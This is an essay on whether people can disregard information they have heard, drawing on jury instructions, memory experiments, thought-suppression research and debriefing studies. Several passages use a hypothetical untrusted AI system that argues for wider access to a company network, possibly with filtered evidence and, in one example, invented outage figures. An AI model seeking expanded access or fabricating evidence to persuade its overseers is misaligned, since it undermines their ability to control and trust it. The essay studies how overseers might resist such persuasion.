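# Whether people can hear information and then disregard it

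## What it means to hear something and disregard it

Suppose a witness tells a jury that the defendant confessed, but the judge rules the confession inadmissible and tells the jurors to ignore it. She expects them to reach the verdict they would have reached had the witness never mentioned a confession, even though they will still remember it. Courts have put the standard in nearly those words. A California pattern instruction, which the state's Supreme Court quoted in *People v. Carrera* (1989), requires jurors to treat stricken evidence "as though you had never heard of it". In *Crisp v. State Bank*, the judge told jurors who had heard a letter read aloud that the case stood as though the letter "had never been in the case at all".

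People make the same request outside court. A newspaper retracts a story its readers have already read, or a psychologist tells a volunteer that the test score she received an hour ago was made up. In each case, disregarding the information means judging and acting as one would have without it. A juror cannot check by introspection whether she has met this counterfactual standard, because she has no access to the opinion she would otherwise have formed.

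American courts presume that jurors can meet the standard, or come close enough. Thomas (2023) restated this presumption for the Supreme Court in *Samia v. United States*, a murder case. A federal agent had told the jury that one defendant, Carl Stillwell, confessed to driving the van in which "the other person" shot a woman. The trial judge instructed the jurors to consider the confession only against Stillwell, and not against Adam Samia, whom the prosecution accused of firing the gun. The Supreme Court let Samia's conviction stand. The Court does make exceptions to the presumption, and the best known concern confessions. In *Jackson v. Denno* (1964), it declined to trust juries to ignore a confession later ruled inadmissible. In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), it held that an instruction could not adequately protect a defendant named in a co-defendant's confession, because the risk was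 too great that jurors "will not, or cannot" obey.

Judge Learned Hand (1932) denied the presumption in an often-quoted passage from *Nash v. United States*, a bribery case in which the jury was told to use one defendant's written statement as evidence against him alone. Hand called the instruction a recommendation of "a mental gymnastic which is beyond, not only their powers, but anybody's else". He upheld the convictions anyway, because he thought the practice probably helped the search for truth more than it hindered it. In *United States v. Delli Paoli*, Hand (1956) softened this slightly, writing that it might be "extreme" to say that nobody could do it, but that "relatively few persons have any such power". Judge Medina, who sat on the same panel, believed that jurors generally can and do follow such instructions. He thought appeal judges believe otherwise because they review convictions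 and never see the records of acquittals. Both judges argued from experience on the bench and cited no measurements.

### Forgetting, disbelieving, not using, not acting

People disagree about this partly because they treat different mental acts as the same. According to the California Courts of Appeal (2016), a California trial judge told jurors, "Forget you heard it", and said they could not think about the remark, talk about it or consider it as evidence. Some of these instructions are fairly easy to follow, but others are probably impossible.

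Forgetting means the person can no longer recall the item. Forgetting does not guarantee the result the judge wants, since a juror might forget a remark but keep the bad impression of the defendant that it left.

Disbelieving information means remembering it but thinking it is false. Retractions are meant to produce disbelief, but most evidence rules are not. A juror may have excellent reasons to believe a confession that the judge has struck out.

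Not using a piece of information means leaving it out when reaching a decision, whether or not one believes it. Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, argues that most evidentiary instructions require only this, and that sceptics who say "you cannot unring a bell" confuse it with forgetting. He adds that legal rules in general assume people can base a decision on some facts and set others aside, so if nobody could, the problem would extend well beyond juries.

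Not acting on an item is a still weaker form of disregarding it, because the item can change a person's belief without changing her decision. Sklansky cites an experiment by Jeffrey Kerwin and David Shaffer in which mock jurors who deliberated together changed their verdicts after an instruction to disregard, but did not change their beliefs. That counts as success for the defendant, because he goes free. It is less comforting for someone who worries about how a persuasive speaker is changing her opinions over many months, since a belief she kept out of one decision can still affect the next.

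A Massachusetts model instruction, *Excluded Question; Stricken Evidence* (2009), says that disregarding evidence may seem hard, but compares it to adding up a column of numbers and then subtracting one of them from the total. The comparison holds only if each piece of evidence contributes a fixed amount. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005), a study of whether trial judges do any better than jurors, gives reasons to doubt this. It reprints a confusing paragraph about sorting things into piles and not doing too many at once, then reveals the paragraph's title, "washing clothes". Readers who know the title can't go back to reading the paragraph as they did before. Similarly, a juror who has heard about a confession may take the defendant's pauses on the stand as signs of guilt. She can then honestly disregard the confession and still interpret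 the pauses that way.

Sklansky answers that jurors rebuild their account of a case throughout the trial as new testimony comes in. They therefore have practice at taking a story apart, and nothing in principle stops them from dropping an item while they do it. This seems right, but it shows only that disregarding information is possible and leaves open how completely people do it.

### Reasons for setting something aside

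The standard for disregarding information well depends on why the listener should disregard it. The simplest reason is that the information is false. A reader who keeps relying on a retracted report will make mistakes, so her own wish to be right gives her a reason to disregard it.

Other evidence is merely unreliable. Courts exclude much hearsay on the theory that jurors would give it more weight than it deserves. Wistrich and colleagues call such rules intrinsic because they are meant to make fact-finding accurate. As Sklansky points out, an instruction could serve that purpose by getting jurors to rely on the evidence less, even if they did not disregard it completely.

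Courts also exclude some information that is true and relevant. What a client told her lawyer may settle the case, but the court keeps it out so that clients will speak freely to their lawyers. Wistrich and colleagues call these rules extrinsic, meaning that they serve some policy even if they make verdicts less accurate. A judge who tells jurors to disregard such information is asking them to decide with less knowledge than they have, so a juror who cares about getting the answer right has a motive to use it anyway.

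Finally, someone may have chosen the item to sway the listener. Filtered evidence consists of true or plausible items selected because they support one conclusion. A rival manufacturer could give a car buyer ten genuine accident reports about one model, and the buyer would learn very little without knowing how many uneventful journeys the rival left out. Checking each report would not help, because they are all accurate.

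### Measuring it with three groups

Nobody can observe what a juror who heard a piece of information would have decided without hearing it. Researchers therefore assign people at random to groups, so that the groups are alike on average, and use one group's decisions to estimate what another group would have decided under different conditions. A proper test needs three groups: people who never hear the information, people who hear it with no instruction to disregard it, and people who hear it and are then told to disregard it.

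Suppose mock jurors read about a burglary and vote. The figures below are invented. Only the last group behaves differently in the second version.

| Group | Convict, version 1 | Convict, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Never exposed to the confession | 40% | 40% |
| Exposed | 60% | 60% |
| Exposed and told to disregard | 55% | 33% |

In version 1, the confession raises convictions by 20 points, from 40 to 60. Among jurors told to disregard it, convictions are at 55, still 15 points higher than among jurors who never heard about it. Those 15 points are the residual influence, which is the difference between people told to disregard an item and comparable people who never received it. The instruction removes 5 of the 20 points, a quarter of the effect.

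Version 2 shows overcorrection, which is also a failure to disregard. The jurors have moved their judgement past where it would have been without the confession, so the residual influence is minus 7 points. According to *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence*, an abstract in the library of the US Office of Justice Programs, jurors do sometimes try so hard to ignore prejudicial evidence that they slant their thinking towards the defendant.

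Both versions depend on the never-exposed group. Suppose an instruction to disregard a confession lowers convictions from 60 to 45 percent. Without that group, a researcher can conclude that the instruction had an effect, but not that the jurors disregarded the confession. They disregarded it only if jurors who never heard it also convict 45 percent of the time. If that rate is 30 percent, half of the confession's effect remained, and if it is 50 percent, the instructed jurors overcorrected.

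A study that leaves out the group that hears the confession without any instruction has the opposite problem. The researcher sees 40 and 55 and concludes that instructions fail, but she doesn't know whether the 55 would have been 60 or 90 without the instruction. Sklansky found this design in several of the 33 mock-jury studies he reviewed. He likens it to testing a drug by comparing treated patients with people who never had the disease, which is a fair way to find out whether the cure is complete but a poor way to find out whether the drug works at all. In *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) avoided both problems by running all three groups in a hypothetical murder trial. They also added a fourth group that received extra help with disregarding the evidence.

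Even the full design measures only an average across jurors. A residual influence of zero could mean that every juror disregarded the confession, or that half were still influenced by it while the other half overcorrected.

With 100 people in each group of version 1, chance alone could easily produce the gap between 60 and 55 percent. A researcher would find no statistically significant difference and might then report that the instruction had no effect, a mistake that Sklansky finds in some of the published work. She would need roughly 1,500 people per group to detect a true 5-point gap four times out of five. Mock-jury studies are much smaller. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, gathered 48 studies with a total of 8,474 participants, an average of fewer than 180 per study across all groups.

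Their method, meta-analysis, combines the results of many studies into one estimate, usually giving larger studies more weight. This makes small effects easier to detect, but it cannot make up for a group missing from the studies. The estimate is also only as representative as the published studies, which Sklansky suspects lean towards striking results and what the researchers already believed.

Since studies use different scales, a meta-analyst converts their results into a common unit called an effect size. One such unit, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 puts the average member of one group above about 69 percent of the other. Another unit, r, is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things go together, such as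 hearing about the confession and voting to convict. For two groups of equal size, a d of 0.5 corresponds to an r of about 0.24. The meaning of either unit depends on which groups the researcher compared. A large difference between the instructed group and the exposed group suggests that the instruction worked, while a large difference between the instructed group and people who never heard the information suggests that the information still influenced those told to disregard it.

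### Listening without updating

"Listen but do not update" is the policy of hearing an argument while keeping one's beliefs and decisions as they were. Someone might well want to adopt it when dealing with an AI system she does not trust. Suppose an engineer must decide whether such a system should get wider access to her company's network, and the system argues that it should. The argument may be sound, or it may rest on filtered evidence or contain an error too subtle for her to find. The more capable the system is, the less she can conclude from finding no error. But if she refuses to read the argument, she may miss a real fault in the network, and she loses evidence of what the system is trying to obtain. So she resolves to read it without changing her view on access, though she still learns something about the system.

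Her position is harder than the juror's in at least one respect. A judge can identify the confession as the thing to disregard, but an argument often works by connecting things the listener already believed. Once she has seen the connection, there may be no separate item to disregard.

The policy can fail in two ways. The engineer may be unable to carry it out, because the argument has changed how she reads everything else without her noticing. Or she may be unwilling. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that a juror who thinks a damning piece of evidence is true may simply decide to use it and do "a bit of rough justice". They also point to reactance, the resistance people put up when they feel someone is threatening their freedom to think or choose. They cite a 1976 experiment by Melvin Snyder and Robert Wicklund, in which people who had supported a position largely reversed themselves when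 told they had "no choice" but to agree with it. An order to ignore something can provoke the same defiance. The engineer gives the order to herself, so reactance may affect her less, but if a good argument convinces her that access is safe, it also gives her a reason to think her policy was a mistake, and so a motive to break it.

The two failures have different remedies. If people cannot disregard what they have heard, the engineer should not read the argument, or somebody who has not read it should make the decision. If they can but would rather not, a good reason or a prior commitment might be enough. Either failure could have produced the 15 points of residual influence in the invented burglary trial, and the three-group design alone cannot distinguish between them.

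## Memory experiments on forgetting and suppressing thoughts on request

Psychologists have tested whether people can literally forget something when told to, usually with lists of words. Hardly anyone cares about remembering a word like "table" the way they might care about a confession, so a participant who fails to forget it probably isn't being defiant or trying to see justice done.

Directed forgetting is the poorer memory people have for material they were told to forget. Researchers produce it in two ways. In the first, the item method, participants see one word at a time, each followed by a cue to remember or forget it. At the end, the experimenter unexpectedly asks them to recall all the words, including those they were told to forget. They usually recall fewer of those than of the words they were told to remember.

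In the list method the cue comes later. Participants study a whole list, believing they will need it, before the experimenter tells them to forget it, perhaps explaining that it was shown by mistake. They then study a second list and are tested on both. A comparison group studies the same two lists but is told to keep remembering the first. The forget group recalls less of the first list than the comparison group. It also tends to recall more of the second, because old material normally interferes with new material and the forget cue reduces this interference. In *Positive Forgetting*, Bjork (1970) signaled people to forget some or all of the pairs of items they had just seen, and those pairs then did not interfere at all with their recall of the pairs they were supposed to keep.

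In the item method, people probably just don't learn the words they are told to forget. A participant can hold each word in mind until the cue arrives and then rehearse it only if the cue tells her to remember. This explanation, called selective rehearsal, fits the finding that people are usually also worse at recognising the forget words. Selective rehearsal is unlikely to help a juror, who has normally understood a remark and connected it with the rest of the case before the judge rules on it.

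Selective rehearsal explains the list method less well, since both groups study the first list in the same way and for the same time before the cue. Bjork and Bjork (2003), in *Intentional Forgetting Can Increase, Not Decrease, Residual Influences of To-Be-Forgotten Information*, favour retrieval inhibition, a process that blocks access to the first list without erasing it. They point out that people can typically recognise the forgotten words as well as the remembered ones, and relearn them as quickly. The forgotten words also keep indirect effects such as priming, in which having seen a word makes it easier to complete from a fragment. In *Continuing Influences of Forgotten Information* (1996), the same two psychologists gave people word fragments to complete and found that the forgotten words primed them as much as the remembered ones did.

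Other psychologists think that the cue changes a person's mental context. People recall events partly by returning to the frame of mind they were in at the time, much as someone remembers an errand on going back to the room where she first thought of it. The forget cue changes the participant's frame of mind between the lists. At the test, it is closer to what it was when she studied the second list, so the first is harder to recall. Good recognition doesn't show whether this account or inhibition is right, because seeing a word again would help in either case. Both accounts hold that the words are still in memory and that the participant only has trouble recalling them.

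People told to forget a list may lose some of its words but keep its theme. In *Influences of Intentional and Unintentional Forgetting on False Memories*, Kimball and Bjork (2002) had people study the fifteen words most strongly associated with a missing word, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream" for "sleep". Those then told to forget the list recalled fewer of its words but falsely recalled the missing word more often. Someone who tries to forget an argument might similarly lose the premises and keep the conclusion, though a word-list experiment cannot establish that.

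### How forgetting can increase influence

Information that people recall poorly may still affect their judgement, so Bjork and Bjork measured a judgement too. They adapted a task that Larry Jacoby and his colleagues had published in 1989, in which people read aloud a list of non-famous names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. Participants later saw a longer list that mixed these names with new ones, and judged whether each belonged to a famous person. The experimenters reminded them that nobody on the first list was famous.

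People who judged the names straight away called 12 percent of the old unknown names famous and 21 percent of the new unknown names. They recognised the old names and correctly concluded that they were not famous. A day later, people called 16 percent of the old names famous and only 8 percent of the new ones. Jacoby proposed that the old names still felt familiar, but people could no longer remember where they had come across them, so they mistook the familiarity for fame.

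Bjork and Bjork replaced the day's delay with an instruction to forget. In each of two experiments, 48 students studied 24 unknown names for five seconds each. The experimenter then pretended he had shown half of the students the wrong list and told them to forget it. He told the other half to keep remembering it. Both groups then studied a list of slightly famous names and spent five minutes on geography and history questions. The experimenter reminded them that everyone on the first list was unknown, and they then judged the fame of 48 names.

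| Unknown names judged famous | Forget group | Remember group |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, names on the first list | 52% | 36% |
| Experiment 1, names not seen before | 21% | 19% |
| Experiment 2, names on the first list | 46% | 27% |
| Experiment 2, names not seen before | 21% | 19% |

The unseen names serve the same purpose as the never-exposed group in a three-group design. Each name was new to half of the students and old to the other half, so the difference between old and new names measures the effect of having seen them. In the first experiment, seeing a name raised false judgements of fame by 17 points among students who tried to remember it and by 31 points among students who tried to forget it. In the second, the figures were 8 and 25. The forget group in the first experiment recognised real minor celebrities it had not studied as famous 42 percent of the time, and it called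 the unknown people whose names it had seen famous more often than that.

In the second experiment the students also said, after each judgement, whether they had seen the name earlier that day. The forget group recognised 65 percent of the old unknown names and the remember group 77 percent, so the forget group forgot more than people usually do with the list method. Some students in the forget group remembered a name but assigned it to the famous list. Others called a name famous without remembering that they had seen it, which happened 12 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent in the remember group. The remember group did better because more of its members knew where a name had come from and could discount its familiarity.

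The Bjorks attribute the result to inhibition, but a change of mental context would explain it equally well, since a person who cannot get back to the context of the first list cannot tell that a name belonged to it. On either explanation, forgetting removed the knowledge people needed to correct their judgement but not the feeling that made the correction necessary.

The Bjorks infer that instructions to jurors might be "worse than useless", which goes well beyond their data. A confession sways a juror by its content, whereas the names in the experiments could influence people only through familiarity, and a juror will rarely forget that someone mentioned a confession. The experiments also compared trying to forget only with trying to remember, so they don't show whether an instruction to forget is worse than no instruction.

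The two psychologists make a similar conjecture about persuasion but did not test it. Someone trying to forget an argument may forget that it came from an unreliable source and still find it convincing. This would be bad for the engineer who has read an untrusted AI system's case for wider network access, because her main protection is knowing that the case came from that system.

### The white bear

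Trying not to think about something differs from forgetting it, and is probably closer to what a conscientious juror attempts in the jury room. For *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked 34 students to sit alone and say everything that came to mind into a tape recorder. After a practice period, half spent five minutes trying not to think of a white bear, ringing a bell whenever they did, and then five minutes trying to think of one. The other half did the tasks in reverse order.

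Students who were trying not to think about the bear still mentioned it or rang the bell more than once a minute, usually when they had finished one thought and had not yet found another. When they were then free to think about the bear, they produced about 22 mentions or bell rings in five minutes, compared with about 16 for students who had thought about it from the start. This is ironic rebound, in which a thought returns more often than before because a person tried to suppress it.

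Wegner and colleagues explained the rebound by the way people distract themselves. A student trying not to think of a white bear looks at the light switch, then the table, then thinks about lunch, and comes to associate each of these with the bear, so that they later remind her of it. If this is right, a student who always turns to the same distraction should form fewer such associations. In a second experiment, the researchers told one group to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind. This did not reliably reduce thoughts of the bear during suppression, but it significantly reduced them afterwards.

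The researchers also considered whether the students were rebelling against an order. They doubted it, because an order to think about the bear restricts a person's freedom too, and it did not make the other group avoid the bear with equal energy later on. Other researchers have continued to propose this kind of rebellion, called reactance, as an explanation, so the question of whether people are unable or unwilling to suppress a thought comes up here too.

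Wegner later set out a broader account, ironic process theory, in which two processes run at once. One makes an effortful search for distractions. The other watches for the unwanted thought, with almost no effort, so that the search can restart if the thought appears. But watching for white bears keeps the idea of a white bear close to mind. This does little harm as long as the search keeps finding other things to think about.

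Now suppose the person must also memorise a string of digits. This extra demand, which psychologists call cognitive load, uses up the effort she needs to search for other thoughts, but she keeps watching for the unwanted one because that takes very little effort. She still quickly notices anything to do with white bears but has no other thought to replace it with. The theory therefore predicts that under load she will think of the bear more than if she had been trying to think of it. It explains rebound similarly. When she stops suppressing the thought, she also stops searching for others, while the bear is still close to mind.

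Abramowitz, Tolin and Street combined the controlled studies then available in *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (2001) and found a "small to moderate" rebound of suppressed thoughts. Its size varied with the kind of thought and how researchers counted it. People with clinical diagnoses did not show a larger rebound than others, though few of the studies included such people.

Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, gathered 31 studies and separated those that imposed a load from those that did not. Without load, suppression worked while people were doing it (d = −1.38). The average suppressor had fewer target thoughts than about 92 percent of the people who were trying to concentrate on the target. With load, the average suppressor had more target thoughts than about 63 percent of the concentrators (d = 0.34). Both results fit the theory.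 The rebound after suppression was d = 0.19 overall. It was 0.08 in the three comparisons that had imposed a load, but that estimate is too imprecise to show whether load affects rebound.

The rebound is the least certain of these figures. Small studies with striking results are easier to publish, and when Wang and colleagues corrected for this, the rebound shrank to −0.07, which they could not distinguish from zero. They warn that the correction works poorly when studies vary as much as these do. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, reviewed the same evidence and noted that the effect was the opposite of a rebound in 18 percent of the cases in the 2001 meta-analysis and 46 percent of those in the 2020 one. She concludes that researchers have not convincingly demonstrated paradoxical effects in healthy people. The short-term effect of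 suppression remains after the same correction, although it falls to about −0.53.

The load result is less firm than it looks, because it rests on only seven comparisons with 355 people. The five that found an ironic effect all used indirect measures, such as reaction times, while the two that found the opposite relied on people reporting their own thoughts. Wang and colleagues list only one comparison that used an indirect measure of immediate suppression without any load. That experiment, with 29 people, also found an ironic effect, a large one of 0.99. People may under-report forbidden thoughts that indirect measures detect. If so, some of the apparent effect of load comes from how researchers measured the thoughts.

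Wang and colleagues included only studies that compared people suppressing a thought with people deliberately concentrating on it, because the theory is about efforts that backfire. But load interferes with concentrating as well as with suppressing, so part of the positive effect may come from concentrators whose minds wandered. These comparisons also don't include people who never encountered the thought, so they cannot measure residual influence.

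### Stopping a memory when a reminder appears

In 2001, Michael Anderson and Collin Green introduced a rival procedure, called think/no-think, that has led many cognitive psychologists to the opposite view of suppression. Participants first learn several dozen word pairs until the first word of a pair brings the second to mind. The experimenter then shows them the first words of most of the pairs again. For some pairs, they must recall the second word, and for others, they must look at the first word while keeping the second out of mind. The remaining pairs serve as a baseline. Finally, participants take a surprise test on the second words of all the pairs.

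According to Niczyporuk, people recall the suppressed words less well than the baseline words, which they had learned equally well and then not seen again. This suggests that suppression itself impairs recall, whereas poorer recall than for the practised words would show only that practice helps. The effect grows with more attempts at suppression. It remained when Anderson and Green paid people for each word they recalled correctly, so participants were probably not just keeping quiet about words they had been told to avoid.

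Researchers use a new cue to test whether suppression makes the word itself less accessible or only weakens its link to the original cue. For example, if a participant learned to pair a word with "roach" and then suppressed "roach", researchers might later ask her for an insect beginning with r. People often do worse on this test too, which suggests that the suppressed word itself has become less accessible. Brain imaging gives some support for this, since activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in retrieving memories, falls when people stop a memory in this way.

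Niczyporuk reports that many laboratories have replicated the basic forgetting effect, and that a meta-analysis by Clark and colleagues found it with both the original and the fresh cues. The result with fresh cues is less robust, however, and it is the main evidence that people can suppress the content itself. She also cites evidence for such suppression from tests of implicit memory, which detect a memory's effects without asking anyone to recall it. If those results hold up, repeatedly stopping a memory may reduce some of the indirect influence that a simple instruction to forget leaves intact.

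The white bear and think/no-think experiments conflict less than their conclusions do. Wegner's students had to avoid thinking about a white bear for minutes at a time, with no particular cue to respond to. The experimenter then invited them to think about it and counted how often they did. In think/no-think experiments, participants repeatedly suppress a memory for a few seconds when its reminder appears, and later try to recall it. A person could easily find a word harder to recall and still think about it often once she had recalled it.

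Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, brought this procedure closer to everyday life. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they asked 120 adults in 16 countries to list events they feared might happen, along with neutral events and hopes, and to choose a reminder word for each. Over three days of online training, 61 participants practised suppressing fears and 59 practised suppressing neutral events. Each reminder appeared for four seconds, during which they had to recognise the event and then stop themselves from imagining it. They did this 36 times for each event.

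Immediately afterwards, participants recalled fewer central details of the suppressed events than of comparable events they had left alone, and the suppressed events had lost more vividness. If suppression made thoughts rebound, at least some people should have ended up with stronger fears, but only one person in the whole sample recalled more details of the suppressed events than before. Six of the 61 people who suppressed fears found them more vivid, but five found their unsuppressed fears more vivid too. The training group also reported lower anxiety and depression, and the improvement in depression lasted three months.

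When Mamat and Anderson tested people again after three months, they no longer detected any difference in recall or vividness between suppressed events and the others. They also found no rebound. The results give good reason to doubt that suppression must backfire, but much weaker reason to think that anyone can suppress an idea permanently. The participants also had a strong incentive to cooperate, since few people want to keep vividly imagining a disaster. A fear that has become less vivid may still seem just as likely to come true.

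### Words, thoughts and understood arguments

None of the participants in these experiments had to evaluate an argument. They tried to forget or suppress things like unrelated words on a list or the thought of a white bear, which don't support any conclusion. The experiments show that people can control access to a particular memory to a degree and for a while. They did not test whether a person who has understood an argument can return to her earlier opinion.

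Forgetting is not enough to make people disregard information. Students in the fame experiments who followed the instruction to forget lost track of where they had seen the names, and made worse judgements than students who remembered. Forgetting does not seem to be necessary either. Jacoby's participants were least misled when they took the test at once, with the list still fresh. They could then use the simple rule that anyone on the first list was unknown. But remembering does not guarantee success. The Bjorks' remember group could use the same rule, and the first list's names still misled them, by 17 points in one experiment and 8 in the other.

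The engineer has a weaker rule. Knowing that the AI system made an argument gives her reason to be careful with it, but does not show that the conclusion is false. She would also find it hard to practise suppression as Mamat and Anderson taught it. Their participants saw one reminder at a time and knew exactly which event to keep out of mind. Her reminders are the network diagrams and access requests she works with all day, and there may be no single item for her to keep out. If she tries to suppress every thought connected with the argument, she must do it while making a complicated decision, and ironic process theory predicts that suppression will fail under that kind of mental load.

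She could also think about the argument constantly without being persuaded by it, as people do with advertising jingles and the claims of politicians they dislike. How often a thought returns is a poor measure of how far it has changed someone's mind. Judging by the fame experiments, she would do better to write down the argument and note that it came from the system than to try to forget it.

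## Experiments that give false feedback and then reveal it

Professional codes require psychologists who deceive participants to tell them the truth afterwards, which is called debriefing. Participants who believe the debriefing have no reason to use what they heard, because the experimenter made it up. A juror, by contrast, might think that using a true but inadmissible confession would help her reach the right answer.

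In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard reported the classic experiments of this kind, with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity and empathy. The experimenters then told them how well they had done compared with the average student, but had chosen the scores at random in advance.

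Some participants then received an outcome debriefing, in which they learned that the experimenters had made up the scores. Anderson, Lepper and Ross recall in *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980) that participants understood and accepted this. But those who had "succeeded" still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those who had "failed". This is called belief perseverance, the survival of a belief after the evidence that produced it has been fully discredited.

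In the second experiment, observers watched a participant receive her false score and then overheard her debriefing. They also continued to judge her by that score. Because the score was not about the observers, flattered or wounded pride cannot fully explain the effect.

Other participants received a process debriefing, in which the experimenter also explained how such beliefs can outlast the evidence for them. Ross and colleagues report that this generally eliminated participants' mistaken views of themselves. Most people who fail to disregard a false score therefore seem able to do so with more help. But participants who have just heard this mistake described may also try to avoid appearing to make it, so we can't tell from their ratings whether they changed their beliefs or just their answers.

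Members of the same research group later found similar perseverance after false feedback about people's persuasiveness and logical reasoning. Greenspan and Loftus (2021) review later work on debriefing in *What happens after debriefing?* and report that standard debriefings often leave some of the effect of false feedback in place. Debriefings tend to work better when they explain how the experimenters staged the feedback, or when they are longer and more personal.

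### The two firefighters

People have many sources of information about their own abilities, and they care how able they are. Anderson and colleagues tested whether a belief would also survive if it concerned something impersonal and rested on almost no evidence. They gave Stanford undergraduates descriptions of two firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful, along with each man's answers to five questions about whether to take a risk. Half the students read that the successful firefighter preferred risky choices, and the other half read that he preferred cautious ones.

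In the first experiment, with 70 students, everyone who read the cases wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found. Two thirds of them then learned that the cases had been doctored and that the researchers did not know the true relationship. Finally, the students estimated how often superior and inferior firefighters would choose the risky option on five new questions. A control group of ten made the same estimates without learning which firefighter had succeeded.

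The control group expected superior firefighters to choose the risky option 19 percentage points more often than inferior ones. Students who had read about a successful risk-taker put the difference at 42 points if they had not been debriefed and 32 if they had. Those who had read about a successful cautious firefighter put it at −11 points without debriefing and −6 with it. So after debriefing, the first group was still 12 or 13 points above the control group, and the second was about 25 points below it. These gaps are imprecise because the control group had only ten people, but the two debriefed groups clearly disagreed with each other, and they differed only in the stories they had read, which they knew to be unreliable.

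A second experiment, with results from 60 students, tested whether writing an explanation contributed to this. This time the debriefing described both cases as entirely fictitious. The table shows the same measure, the expected difference in risky choices between superior and inferior firefighters. Each average is based on ten students.

| Story the student read | Not debriefed, no explanation | Debriefed, no explanation | Debriefed after writing an explanation |
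|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taker succeeded | 42.1 | 26.1 | 37.1 |
| Cautious man succeeded | −38.5 | −9.9 | −30.5 |
| Gap between the two stories | 80.6 | 36.0 | 67.6 |

Debriefing removed more than half of the gap among students who had not written an explanation, but 84 percent of it remained among those who had. The students also predicted whether four new trainees would succeed, and the gap in these predictions was too small to distinguish from chance among debriefed students who had not written an explanation.

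In the second experiment, every student who wrote an explanation was also debriefed, so it is unclear whether writing one protected the belief against the debriefing or made the belief stronger to begin with. Either way, students who had explained the relationship ended up further from what they should have believed after the debriefing.

### Reasons that outlast the evidence

Anderson and colleagues propose that people who notice a relationship look for its cause, and that their causal explanation then no longer depends on the evidence that prompted it. A student who reads that the risk-taker succeeded reasons that a firefighter must sometimes run into a burning building without hesitating. This explanation is just as plausible after the experimenter withdraws the case. A student who reads the opposite story reasons that impulsive firefighters get themselves killed, which is also plausible.

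The students' written explanations gave some support to this account. Some students offered a general principle of this kind, while others only restated that the better firefighter had made more risky, or more cautious, choices. In the first experiment, students who gave a general principle held on to the belief more strongly after the debriefing. The second experiment showed the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant. These are correlations, and students who found the relationship convincing from the start may have found it easier to think of a principle.

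The engineer deciding on an AI system's network access could have the same trouble. Suppose the system claims that wider access would have prevented most of last year's outages, and she remembers two outages that fit. If a colleague shows her that the system invented its figures, she can disregard them, but she will still remember the two outages, which were real and which she thought of herself.

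This makes it less obvious that perseverance is irrational. Anderson and colleagues concede that bad evidence can lead someone to notice a real causal mechanism or recall good evidence she had underrated, and that she may then be right to keep some of her new belief. But they reply that they could lead students to either of two opposite conclusions just as easily, and the true relationship cannot be both more positive and more negative than students would otherwise have thought.

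That reply shows that at least one group went wrong, but not what any particular student should have done. Each of her reasons may be sound, but she mistakenly treats them as a fair sample. They are evidence she filtered herself, because an experimenter's random choice led her to look for reasons on only one side. If she had spent as long thinking of reasons why the opposite might be true, she could have judged much better how much to keep.

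Relying on the false information would also be sensible if the participants doubted the debriefing. Greenspan and Loftus mention the worry that participants, having been deceived once, will take the debriefing for another deception. Anderson and colleagues asked about this at the end. Every student could describe the debriefing accurately, and none voiced suspicion of it. They thought that the relationship they had read about was the true one and that the cases were irrelevant. One student who had read about a successful risk-taker was worried for the researchers, since "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

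### Knowing in advance that the feedback is false

In all these experiments, participants believed the information for a while before they learned that it was false. But someone who means to listen without updating decides to disregard the information before she hears it. Daniel Wegner, Gary Coulton and Richard Wenzlaff tested something close to this in *The Transparency of Denial* (1985). They told participants in advance that the feedback would be false, and then gave it to them. Participants' judgements still leaned towards the feedback afterwards.

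This result counts against the policy of listening without updating. The participants knew exactly which information to disregard, and why, before they heard it. If perseverance happened only because people are slow to give up beliefs they sincerely held, the briefing should have prevented it.

The causal account is consistent with the result if people also explain things they don't believe. Anderson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explaining a hypothetical event in someone's life made the event seem more likely. A participant who hears that she did well, even from someone who has just told her to expect a lie, may remember times she read a friend's mood correctly. If so, a warning should help more if it also stops her from looking for reasons she did well, or makes her look for reasons she did badly too, which just telling her the feedback is false doesn't do.

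The engineer has an advantage over Wegner's participants because she can test many of the steps in an argument, while a false score contains nothing to check. But knowing that their feedback was worthless did not completely protect the participants from its influence. The engineer knows only that her source is untrustworthy, which may well protect her less.

### Taking back a false memory

More recent research on debriefing comes largely from psychologists who plant false memories and then have to remove them. In the second of two experiments, Greenspan and Loftus showed 439 students a short video of a theft. Some of the students then answered questions containing two false details: that a woman's gray jacket was red, and that the thief stole a camera instead of a wallet. At the end of the session, students received no debriefing, a typical one or an enhanced one. In the typical debriefing,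 students were told that the study had contained misinformation. In the enhanced one, they were also told how memory errors arise and that the stolen camera was a false detail, but the jacket was not mentioned.

About a week later, the students took the memory test again. The table shows how many of the misled students who had accepted a false detail still accepted it.

| False detail | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Enhanced debriefing |
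|---|---|---|---|
| Red jacket, never named as false | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Stolen camera, named only in the enhanced debriefing | 76% | 65% | 18% |

The typical debriefing barely helped, and the explanation of memory errors did not noticeably help with the jacket. Process debriefing had succeeded in 1975, but participants in that study already knew which information was false and needed help disregarding it. The students who had watched the theft mostly did not know which information was false. Once the misled students knew, they were not detectably more likely to name the camera than students who had never been misled.

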